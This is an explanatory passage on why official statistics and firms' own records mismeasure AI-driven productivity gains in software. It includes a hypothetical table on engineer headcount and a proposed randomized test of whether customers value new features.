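Official statistics probably understate the gain from AI in software. Price indexes can miss improvements that cost little to make, GDP leaves out some benefits to users, and when the same team writes more in-house software, the extra output may not count as extra investment. Spending on reorganisation also lowers measured productivity at first. Revenue per employee similarly understates the gain when a firm improves its product without raising the price.

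Firms' own records are more likely to overstate the productivity gain. Code and pull requests can grow much faster than useful output, especially once managers set targets for them, and estimates of time saved count all the hours that work would have taken by hand, even if nobody would have paid for it. A firm can therefore report that its output doubled while national statistics barely change, even if both figures are correct by their own definitions. The gap between them doesn't show how much of the true gain is missing, because the errors have different causes and won't necessarily cancel out.

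Even with better price indexes, the example firm wouldn't know how many engineers it needs. An engineer who costs $120,000 a year may be worth employing if rivals have improved their programs and 40% of subscribers would leave if the firm didn't keep up, but probably not if subscribers don't care about the new features.

| | Customers expect more | New features are useless |
|---|---|---|
| Features per engineer | doubled | doubled |
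| Revenue per engineer | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Revenue without the extra features | $12m | $20m |
| Effect on profit of cutting 50 engineers | −$2m | +$6m |

The firm's accounts contain only the first two rows, which are identical in both cases, although keeping all 100 engineers is sensible in the first case and wasteful in the second. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey in which executives reported larger productivity gains than the measured figures showed. The gains seemed to come mainly through innovation and demand instead of cost cutting. These executives could be in either position, because the results are what one would expect if customers were getting better products for the same money or if managers were impressed by how much their engineers were shipping.

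A firm can test whether customers need new features by withholding some from randomly chosen subscribers and comparing renewal rates with those of other subscribers. If the rates are the same, customers probably didn't need those features. The test could miss a slow loss of customers to a competitor, particularly when contracts last a year or more.
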